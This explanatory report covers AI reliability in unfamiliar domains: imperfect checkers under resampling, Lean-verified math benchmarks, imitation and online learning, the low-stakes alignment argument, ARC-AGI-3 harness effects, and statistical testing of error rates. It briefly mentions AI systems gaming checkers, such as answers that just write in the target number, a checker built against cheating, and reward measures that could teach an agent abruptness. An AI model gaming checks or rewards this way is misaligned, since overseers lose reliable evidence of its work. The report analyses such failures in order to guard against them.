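Most checkers make mistakes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined how these mistakes affect systems that generate many answers and keep one that passes. People were enthusiastic about this approach partly because the share of tasks with at least one correct answer had been shown to rise predictably with the number of attempts. That share includes tasks where nobody can tell which answer is correct. In coding and reasoning, the available checkers are often unit tests (short programs that test parts of the code) or language models acting as judges, and both let some wrong answers through.

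Suppose the programmer's tests accept every right fix and 5% of wrong ones.

| Per 1,000 attempts | 10% success rate | 2% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right fixes, all accepted | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong fixes | 900 | 980 |
| Wrong fixes accepted (5% of these) | 45 | 49 |
| All accepted fixes | 145 | 69 |
| Share of accepted fixes that are right | 69% | 29% |

If $f$ is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, the general formula is

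$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}$$

More attempts make it more likely that the tests accept a fix, but they don't make an accepted fix more likely to be right. At a 2% success rate, a programmer who stops at the first accepted fix and allows up to 20 attempts gets a right one 22% of the time, a wrong one 54% of the time and nothing 24% of the time. With a perfect checker, she would get nothing 67% of the time. The imperfect tests turn most of those failures into wrong fixes that she believes are right.

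An imperfect checker is therefore less useful in an unfamiliar domain, for the same reason that the sepsis alarm's warnings were less reliable at a hospital with less sepsis. The tests are the same, but they now have more wrong fixes to catch for each right one, and they may catch a smaller share of them because their writers had the old domain's mistakes in mind. If the success rate is 2% and the tests accept 10% of wrong fixes, only 17% of accepted fixes are right. For 95% of accepted fixes to be right, the tests can accept at most about 0.6% of wrong fixes at a 10% success rate, and about 0.1% at a 2% success rate.

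A weak checker still works well as a filter. At a 2% success rate, a programmer who reads every attempt has to read 50 on average to find a working fix, but only three or four if she reads just the ones that pass the tests. If she adds a second checker that also accepts 5% of wrong fixes, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, the two together accept 0.25% of wrong fixes, and 89% of the fixes that pass both are right. She would not get that improvement from two test suites that both omit the same case, such as an empty file.

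A checker that rejects every wrong answer but also half of the right ones makes success less likely, though the programmer can trust any answer that passes. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, the chance that it is right and also passes is 5%. The chance of getting at least one accepted right answer in twenty attempts then falls from 88% to 64%.

Later benchmarks of unsolved mathematical problems show how hard it is to build a reliable checker, even for one problem at a time. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes two benchmarks that use programs to check answers. HorizonMath accepts a formula if its value matches a known number to high precision, so it needs a language model to catch answers that simply write the number in. FrontierMath: Open Problems has a custom checking program for each problem. In July 2026 its developers removed two problems because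 their programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

### Tasks beyond the system

The retry formula also assumes that failing one attempt doesn't make failing the next more likely. In practice, a system often fails the same task repeatedly because the task is beyond it. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance per attempt on a fifth of its tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate is 10%, so the formula predicts that 20 attempts at each task with a perfect checker will solve 88% of the tasks, but they solve only about 20%. Whenever some tasks are harder than others, using the average success rate in the formula overestimates the benefit of retries.

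Impossible tasks also cause an imperfect checker to accept more wrong answers. The agent can never solve them, so any answer the checker accepts is wrong, and each retry is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. The table uses the same agent and a checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers. The agent stops at the first accepted answer.

| Attempts allowed per task | Right answers per 1,000 tasks | Wrong answers accepted | No answer | Share of accepted answers that are right |
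|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 45 | 855 | 69% |
| 3 | 170 | 123 | 707 | 58% |
| 20 | 190 | 523 | 287 | 27% |

So the share of accepted answers that are right stays constant only when every task is equally hard. In this example, raising the limit from 3 attempts to 20 adds 20 right answers and 400 wrong ones. Someone with an imperfect checker should set a low limit on attempts and treat repeated failure as a sign that the task may be too hard for the system.

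*FrontierMath Tier 4* gives an early example of a model failing on many of the same problems when it tries again. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, gave GPT-5 Pro, an older OpenAI model, the same 48 very hard mathematical problems twice. The model solved six each time and eight different problems in total. If every problem had been equally hard and the two runs independent, the expected total would have been about 11. The sample is small, and the two runs used different software.

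### Open problems with a proof checker

Mathematics suits retries unusually well because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Lean's core program, the kernel, verifies each step and accepts or rejects the whole proof.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, released in September 2026, uses Lean to test AI systems on 68 conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026. Most come from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose those he considered most interesting and difficult. To solve a conjecture, a system must prove or disprove it.

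The checker is designed to catch cheating. It compiles the system's submission in isolation and compares it with a trusted copy of the conjecture, to confirm that it proves exactly the same statement with the same definitions and no unapproved assumptions. It then runs the whole proof through the kernel again. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that Lean surely contains bugs but that false acceptances should be exceedingly rare.

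In the official test, each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models solved none. Astra also disproved a third, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because the attempt cost $405. They then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, it solved five.

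| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others, tried two to five times each | 0 of 172 | |

The official run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 for each conjecture solved. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five solved. The 14 successful attempts cost less than $4,600 in total, so about 98% of the money went on failed attempts, and the price of a successful attempt is a very poor guide to the cost of getting one.

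Retries clearly helped with conjectures 548 and 571, each of which Astra solved in one of three attempts. But its successes were far more concentrated than the retry formula predicts from its average success rate. If the 14 successes had fallen at random among the 192 attempts in the table, they would have covered about a dozen conjectures instead of five. Astra might still solve some of the 56 unsolved conjectures with more attempts, because a system with a 20% chance per attempt fails three times in a row about half the time. The budgets and settings also varied, so the attempts are not a controlled test of retrying.

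By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a newer OpenAI model. For some of these conjectures, a better system may have helped more than another round of attempts with the old one.

The strict checker also rejects correct arguments that the system cannot put into Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, the written proof took 18 pages. Epoch AI reports that the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a derivation of a known result that the written proof could cite. The benchmark may therefore substantially underestimate how much mathematics these systems can do.

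### Manuscripts with and without machine-checked proofs

Without a machine check, a confident proof from an AI system can be weak evidence that a result is true. First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, set ten research problems with unpublished solutions. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that when the organisers tested systems such as GPT 5.2 Pro, the systems produced confident proofs for all ten problems, and two of the proofs survived expert review. OpenAI entered a newer model. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts rejected one proof OpenAI had been confident about, but the company still thought at least five of the model's proofs were probably correct. In the second round, Adamczewski and Bloom note, AI systems got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. Grading 39 submissions took thirty expert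 referees.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, so dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give the model's success rate.

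Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release of 700 AI mathematics papers came with a computer-checkable Lean proof. OpenAI warned that results without one might contain errors. A day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that one contained a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and the other two relied on a construction invalidated by the same error. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Accounts differ on whether its own audit or outside experts found the error.

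When one result relies on another, their failures are not independent. A checker that took the first paper as given could have accepted both later papers.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the results without Lean proofs. Experts can't tell from the three withdrawals how much safer the machine-checked results are. They would need to read a fair sample of both checked and unchecked results and count the errors in each group.

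Producing a manuscript now takes a few hours of computing, but checking one without a Lean proof can take a specialist far longer. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts related to his specialism and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the machine-checked results first.

Even a valid Lean proof guarantees only the formal statement, so a mathematician must still confirm that this statement expresses the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The explanation that accompanies the proof can also be wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, with both a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team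 led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean proof solves the problem, so the error is probably not fatal. But anyone who trusted the paper because of the Lean proof would have been relying on an argument that Lean had not checked.

### Whether retries are available

Retries are realistic when attempts are cheap, failures are visible, and a failed attempt changes nothing outside the system. The Erdős runs met all three conditions. An attempt cost a few hundred dollars on a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for years, Lean exposed every failure, and the agent worked in a sealed environment without network access.

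Any budget for repeated attempts has to include the work of checking them. If a specialist must spend a day on each result, an agent with a 2% success rate uses an average of 50 days of her time for every success, even if the computing is cheap. Failures also have to be visible before anyone relies on the result. The sepsis alarm doesn't meet this condition, because when it misses a patient, nothing prompts the staff to look again.

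The third condition matters more as the success rate falls. With a 10% success rate, an agent fails nine times on average before its first success. With a 2% rate, it fails 49 times. If the agent works on a live customer database, any of those failures could delete records. The programmer can often avoid this by giving the agent a copy of the database and applying only the version that passes her checks. Likewise, an airline can have its agent draft a refund, then check the amount before paying it. But an agent that negotiates with a real supplier can't start again from the same point, because the supplier has already seen its first offer.

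## Learning from feedback in the new domain

Unlike plain retries, learning from outcomes can raise a system's chance of success. Developers can retrain the system on those outcomes, or the system can use what it learns as it works.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

When a system takes a sequence of actions, its early actions determine which situations it meets later. Suppose a robot learns to drive by behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. Developers record what a human expert saw and did, then train a model to predict the expert's action. The expert rarely drifts towards the edge of the road, so the recordings contain little about how to steer back. If the robot drifts, its mistake takes it into an unfamiliar domain, where its next action is more likely to be wrong.

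Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors can compound until the loss grows with the square of the task's length. Let $T$ be the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average rate at which the robot departs from the expert's choice in situations that the expert visits. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, then

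$$J(\text{robot}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the extra loss can reach $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$. A system that made 100 unrelated predictions at the same error rate would make only 0.1 mistakes on average.

The worst case can happen. A robot with an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could have a 10% chance of error on the first step and make no errors afterwards. If a wrong first turn adds a penalty of 1 at every step, the expected added penalty is 0.1 × 100, or 10. If the robot instead has a 0.001 chance of making its first mistake at each step it reaches, and that mistake adds a penalty of 1 from that step on, the expected added penalty is about 4.9.

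### Asking the expert about unfamiliar situations

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and developers train a first model on the recordings.
2. The model performs the task and reaches situations that the expert never showed.
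3. The expert states the right action for each of those situations.
4. Developers add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new model on the whole collection and return to step 2.

After several rounds, the developers keep the version that does best in validation. In some variants, the expert also controls some of the actions in early rounds, because an unskilled model may end up in situations that a better one would never reach.

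Suppose the robot now has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

$$J(\text{robot}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\varepsilon$$

If a mistake loses only one step, $u$ is 1 and the extra cost is at most 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. If the expert would lose the equivalent of five steps getting the car back on course, the limit is 0.5. But if one wrong action can send the car off a cliff and ruin all 100 steps, the limit is 10 again. DAgger therefore gives linear growth only when the expert could recover from the robot's mistakes at a cost that does not grow with the length of the task.

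The guarantee for DAgger also requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to $uT$. The simplest version of the proof assumes unlimited data in each round and a strongly convex training loss. Some model in the family must also be able to match the expert across all the situations collected. A robot that gets 99.9% of steps right on the expert's smooth runs may not do so on its own messier ones. The fall from 10 to 0.1 therefore shows how the two limits scale, but doesn't predict how much a particular robot will gain. In experiments with a racing game and Super Mario Bros., Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

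More recent theory suggests that plain imitation is less limited than the quadratic result implies. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. They proved that the total error can grow linearly with the length of the task, even if the expert never labels the situations the model reaches by its own actions.

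Their analysis measures error over whole runs instead of single steps. Suppose the robot would depart from the expert's choices at least once in only 0.1% of the expert's 100-step runs. Even if every departure loses all 100 steps, the expected loss is at most 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 steps. The older result still holds because it is based on an error rate per step, and a rate of 0.001 per step allows departures in up to 10% of runs.

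The linear result requires an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and a model family that includes the expert's rule. The model must also share what it learns across steps, because if it learns a separate rule for each step, growth is quadratic again. Quadratic growth can also be unavoidable when the expert's choices are partly random, unless mistakes are recoverable in a sense similar to DAgger's.

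Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with total reward scaled to be the same for every task length. Longer tasks did not increase the loss. Results for language generation were similar but less clear-cut. Foster and colleagues still think learning from an expert's corrections probably helps in practice, in ways that existing theory does not describe well. For example, a robot whose camera misses something the expert can see might be unable to represent the expert's rule, and the linear guarantee would then not apply as it stands.

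### Online learning and regret

DAgger is a form of online learning, in which a system repeatedly makes a decision, gets feedback on the outcome and updates itself. Researchers measure online learners by their regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of a comparison rule, usually the single fixed rule that would have done best in hindsight. If a spam filter makes 120 mistakes in a year and the best fixed filter would have made 90, its regret is 30.

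A learner is called "no-regret" if its average regret per decision, meaning its average loss minus that of the best fixed rule in hindsight, approaches zero as decisions accumulate. Such a learner may still lose heavily early on, and it may keep making many mistakes if the best fixed rule is a poor one.

A common method is online gradient descent, which adjusts the model after each outcome by a small step that would have reduced the latest loss. If the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate dips where the learner could get stuck, the regret after $T$ decisions is at most

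$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2 T}{2}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $D$ is the distance between the model's starting settings and those of the comparison rule, and $G$ is the steepest slope of the loss. Small steps make the first term large because the model moves slowly towards the better settings. Large steps make the second term large because the model overreacts to individual cases. The best compromise is $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$, which limits the regret to $DG\sqrt{T}$. A hundred times as many decisions then raise the limit tenfold, so the limit per decision falls to a tenth.

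### When no few decisions matter

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, use a similar limit in the low-stakes argument. A situation is low-stakes if no small set of decisions matters much and people care only about average behaviour over a long period. In such a situation, a system doesn't have to generalise correctly to a new domain, because it can do badly for a while and learn from the cases that arise, and the losses while it improves are tolerable.

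The formal goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a reference system that does what its operators want, to the order of

$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of decisions, and $k$ is the delay, measured in decisions, before the system has learned from any given one. The most that one decision can matter is $\rho$, the largest difference in expected value between two possible outputs if the reference system handles everything afterwards. This difference includes later consequences, so if an agent's output corrupts the data that developers will use to retrain it, the damage counts towards $\rho$.

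In the earlier airline example, sending a request to the wrong department cost $10. Suppose the agent learns from the outcome of each request 100 requests later. Order notation leaves out a constant factor, which the table sets to 1.

| Requests | Limit on total shortfall | Limit per request |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $10.00 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1.00 |
| 100,000,000 | $10,000,000 | $0.10 |

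At 10,000 requests the limit is useless, since the agent could misdirect every request without exceeding it. After a million requests, the limit averages $1 per request, which is the amount the airline allowed for this kind of mistake.

If $\rho$ is large, the limit takes many more requests to become useful. For wrong refunds at $200 each, it falls to $1 per request after 400 million requests. For disclosures of another customer's records at $100,000 each, it takes 100 trillion, which is more than any airline will handle. The airline can lower $\rho$ by capping the amount the agent may refund without approval. A $20 cap would reduce the 400 million requests needed to 4 million. The airline can also lower $k$ by retraining more often. Neither step makes online learning suitable for a decision whose first mistake would be irreparable.

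The argument also depends on convexity, which neural networks lack. Training a neural network can get stuck on a rule that is worse than the reference system. If that rule misdirects one more request in every hundred than the reference system, the airline loses an extra 10 cents per request on average, and the total shortfall grows with $T$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$. Supporters expect neural networks to behave roughly as the convex theory predicts when ordinary training can easily find a good rule. They base this on experience with training, and nobody has proved it for neural networks in general.

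Retraining also needs a measure of success that matches what people want. If the airline scores its agent by how quickly customers end the chat, retraining may teach the agent to be abrupt. Decisions that are each low-stakes can also do harm when added together. Thousands of small changes to an airline's booking rules could leave the business in a mess if nobody understands them well enough to give useful feedback.

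### Learning within a task

A system can also learn from what it has already seen in the current session, without any change to its trained weights. In Kumar and Cohen's grid experiment, for example, including corrected steps in the prompt raised a model's success rate at planning routes to 89%. People and a program prepared those corrections. A harder test requires the system to find out for itself how an unfamiliar setting works.

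*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a benchmark of this kind, made up of simple games on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. The system gets no instructions, so it has to discover what its actions do and what counts as winning, then use what it learns in later, harder levels. The games avoid words and cultural symbols, and the private games used for official scores are deliberately different from the public examples. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter.

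The score rewards learning from few actions. If a person needs $h$ actions to complete a level and the system needs $a$, the system's score for that level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above the human standard. The human standard comes from a better-than-average player, chosen separately for each level. A system that takes twice as many actions gets 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, they have weights of 1 to 5, so a system that completes only the first three levels with twice the human number of actions scores 0.25 × 6/15, or 10%. Blind trial and error therefore earns very little, even when it succeeds.

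At the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that those two later models scored lower, at 0.43% and 0.18%. By the end of July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that passes information between a model and the game.

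ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's internal reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations. The table shows results for three of the reasoning settings reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with the cost of each test to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
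|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra also scored 96.7% using the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. Keeping its earlier reasoning therefore helped Astra more than extra thinking before each move. In the Standard harness, Astra cost more to run with less thinking because it took more actions to solve the games.

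The adapter followed a dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol could see its past moves but not its reasons for making them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised long records, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, so a score well below 100% can still match an ordinary player's.

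The ARC Prize Foundation had kept its harness simple because software tailored to particular games can hide a model's weaknesses. One specially built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. OpenAI's settings, by contrast, contain no strategy for the games. OpenAI also uses them in its products, so customers of those products have good reason to use the higher score. The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with earlier models. Widespread comparisons of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixed the two harnesses, and TNW acknowledges making this mistake in its launch coverage.

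Models are unlikely to have memorised the private games, but some of the progress since March may come from practice on similar ones. The foundation believes that developers' training data came to cover its two earlier benchmarks densely, intentionally or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for those puzzles without being given it.

The games also provide unusually good feedback. Each action has an immediate result, the rules stay the same, and nothing changes while the system thinks. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's caution that closed, predictable puzzles do not capture the complexity of the real world. Astra's scores are strong evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar rules from clear and prompt feedback. They are much weaker evidence of how a model would perform in a hospital or an airline, where feedback is often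 unclear and slow.

### Outcomes that arrive late

A customer may not notice a wrong refund for weeks. If the airline treats every refund without a complaint as correct, it will underestimate the error rate in its newest data. Suppose the agent made 10,000 refunds a week ago and customers have complained about 40 of them. The error rate appears to be 0.4%, below the airline's limit of 0.5%. If past records show that only half of complaints arrive within a week, a better estimate is 80 wrong refunds, or 0.8%.

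The airline can correct for the delay by dividing the complaints so far by the share that normally arrives in that time, or it can train only on refunds old enough for nearly all complaints to have come in. The correction assumes that customers in the new market complain as quickly as those in the old one, so the airline should check this by tracking some early refunds until nearly all their complaints have arrived. Waiting avoids that assumption but raises $k$, because the agent makes more decisions before it learns from any of them. An early signal, such as a clerk's same-day review of a sample of refunds, shortens the wait as long as it agrees with the final outcomes.

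### Outcomes that depend on the system's decision

In DAgger, the expert gives the right action for every situation the robot reaches. Most deployed systems get less feedback, often only the outcome that followed their decision, and the decision may itself change that outcome.

At hospital B in the earlier sepsis example, 255 of 1,225 alarms were true. Suppose that early antibiotics cure 102 of those 255 patients before any test confirms sepsis, so the records list their alarms as false. The share of true alarms then appears to be 12.5% instead of 20.8%. A model retrained on these records would learn to give lower risks to patients like those 102 and would stop raising alarms for them, even though they benefited most from the alarms.

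Staff can reduce this error by taking blood samples before the first dose, though these tests miss some cases. Doctors can also review the records from before treatment and judge whether sepsis was likely. Outcomes from before staff began acting on the alarm don't have this bias, so the hospital should keep them in the training data.

Staff may never check patients who trigger no alarm. Hospital B has 8,775 such patients, 45 of whom have sepsis. If staff examine a random tenth of the 8,775, they will find four or five cases on average, each representing ten. They can learn more from the same effort by checking half of the patients just below the alarm's cut-off and one in fifty of the rest. The calculation must then count each checked patient near the cut-off as two patients and each of the others as fifty, or the retrained model will exaggerate the risk among patients with no alarm.

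### A domain that keeps changing

Old outcomes become misleading when the domain changes, but discarding them leaves fewer cases to learn from. Suppose hospital B admits 1,000 patients a week and uses recent records to estimate its sepsis rate, which is now about 3% and rising by 0.1 percentage points a week. An estimate from the latest week alone has a typical random error of about 0.54 points. An average over 16 weeks has much less random error, but it is 0.75 points below the current rate because it includes older weeks. An average over four weeks has a smaller total error than either, about 0.31 points from random error and lag combined.

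Faster change calls for a shorter training window, and a hospital can choose the length by checking which would have given the best predictions of its recent outcomes. It can also gradually reduce the weight of older cases instead of dropping them at a fixed age. A four-week window might not contain any septic transplant patients, so the hospital can keep rare cases like these in the training data for longer and test every new version of the model on them.

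No window of recent data helps if the domain changes faster than outcomes arrive. If doctors need three months to confirm a diagnosis, the newest confirmed cases are from patients seen three months ago. The hospital can still respond at once to a visible change in its mix of patients, such as a rise in their average age. But if the same signs start to indicate a different illness, the hospital can learn this from outcomes only after doctors confirm the first affected patients' diagnoses.

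## Testing enough to support a claimed error rate

Whatever an organisation does to improve a system, it still needs evidence that the error rate in the new domain is within its limit. Even if a test finds no failures, the failure rate may be above zero, and the number of trials determines how low a rate the test can support.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose an agent fails each trial with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual convention rejects any failure rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

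$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised surgeons to remember it when they read about complication rates of zero. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can't rule out a rate of 3%.

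To claim with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, a tester needs 2,995 trials without a failure. The 95% confidence means that if the agent's failure rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one such test in twenty would finish without a failure. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.1%, because that probability would also depend on what people knew about the agent before the test.

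Many good systems fail a test that allows no failures. To allow up to $k$ failures, the tester needs enough trials that

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} \le 0.05$$

at the highest acceptable rate $p$. The table uses a limit of 0.1%.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% | Chance of passing if it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
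| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | about 17,000 | 77% | over 99% |

An agent that is twice as reliable as necessary therefore fails the shortest test more than three times out of four.

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Suppose she plans to run 2,995 trials and allow no failures. If the agent fails once, she extends the test to 4,740 trials and allows one failure, and if it fails again, she extends the test to 6,290 and allows two. An agent with a 0.1% failure rate would have a 5% chance of passing any one of these tests alone, but extending the test after failures gives it a 9% chance of passing at one of the three stages.

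The rule also assumes independent trials. If a tester makes 3,000 requests by writing 300 requests in ten wordings each, and all wordings of a request succeed or fail together, she has only 300 independent trials, and a test with no failures supports a limit of 1% instead of 0.1%. In real tests, outcomes are usually partly dependent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what testers can claim when they are unsure how much outcomes depend on one another.

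### Rates too low to measure

Showing that an error rate is below a very low limit requires an impractical amount of testing. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety relative to American drivers' 2013 record.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any, to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
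|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The first column of distances is the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and a single death would spoil the result. The last column allows for deaths, and assumes that the cars really are 20% safer and that the test should have an 80% chance of showing it:

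$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_0-\lambda}\right)^2$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the human rate and $\lambda$ the cars' rate. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the cars about 99. That difference of 25 has to stand out from a typical random variation of 10 in the cars' total. The same fleet would need about 500 years.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This matters little here because the 275 million mile figure does not use that distribution, and the 11 billion mile figure involves about a hundred deaths, enough for the distribution to be reasonably accurate. Kalra and Paddock's mileages for injuries and crashes are much lower, and a large commercial fleet such as Waymo's can cover them. But a lower injury rate does not prove a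 lower death rate, since injuries and deaths can have different causes.

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is lower still. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this limit is not unreasonable, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculate that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a test running 10,000 copies continuously would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure.

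Engineers can try to avoid such long tests by running three separately written programs and taking a majority vote. Suppose each program runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, the probability that two or more fail together is about one in 100 million per hour. But if failures can coincide, Butler and Finelli calculate that this probability could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. To show that the programs almost never fail together, engineers would have to measure a rate as low as the one they wanted to prove. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are hard for every program, so even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same cases.

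The lowest error rate that someone can support depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing they can do. Later writers sometimes credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, but the pair rejected this reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011).

### Evidence from outside the test

Bayesian methods combine test results with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate based on what people believed before testing. The results then change those probabilities. This can reduce the amount of testing needed, but only if low failure rates are already likely under the prior.

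Littlewood and Strigini show how little a clean test proves to someone with no prior knowledge. Under one mathematical version of ignorance, a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failure has a probability of

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

of running for another $t$ hours without one. After 1,000 clean hours, it has an even chance of another 1,000 but only a 0.1% chance of another million. There are also several ways to represent ignorance, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that they can give conflicting advice when no failure has occurred.

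In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) avoid specifying a complete prior by using conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from a limited belief and assumes the worst about everything else. In one example, engineers are 90% confident that a driverless car causes at most a hundredth as many deaths per mile as human drivers. The worst case for the remaining 10% of probability is a death rate just above the human one.

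The engineers start with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is safe enough, and a 95% probability requires odds of 19 to 1. Each clean mile slightly favours the lower death rate, so the distance they need is

$$n = \frac{\ln(19/9)}{1.09\times10^{-8} - 1.09\times10^{-10}} \approx 69 \text{ million miles}$$

which is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. If the engineers start with only 10% confidence, they need 476 million miles. The prior therefore makes a difference of about 400 million miles, and anyone who relies on it has to justify it as carefully as the test.

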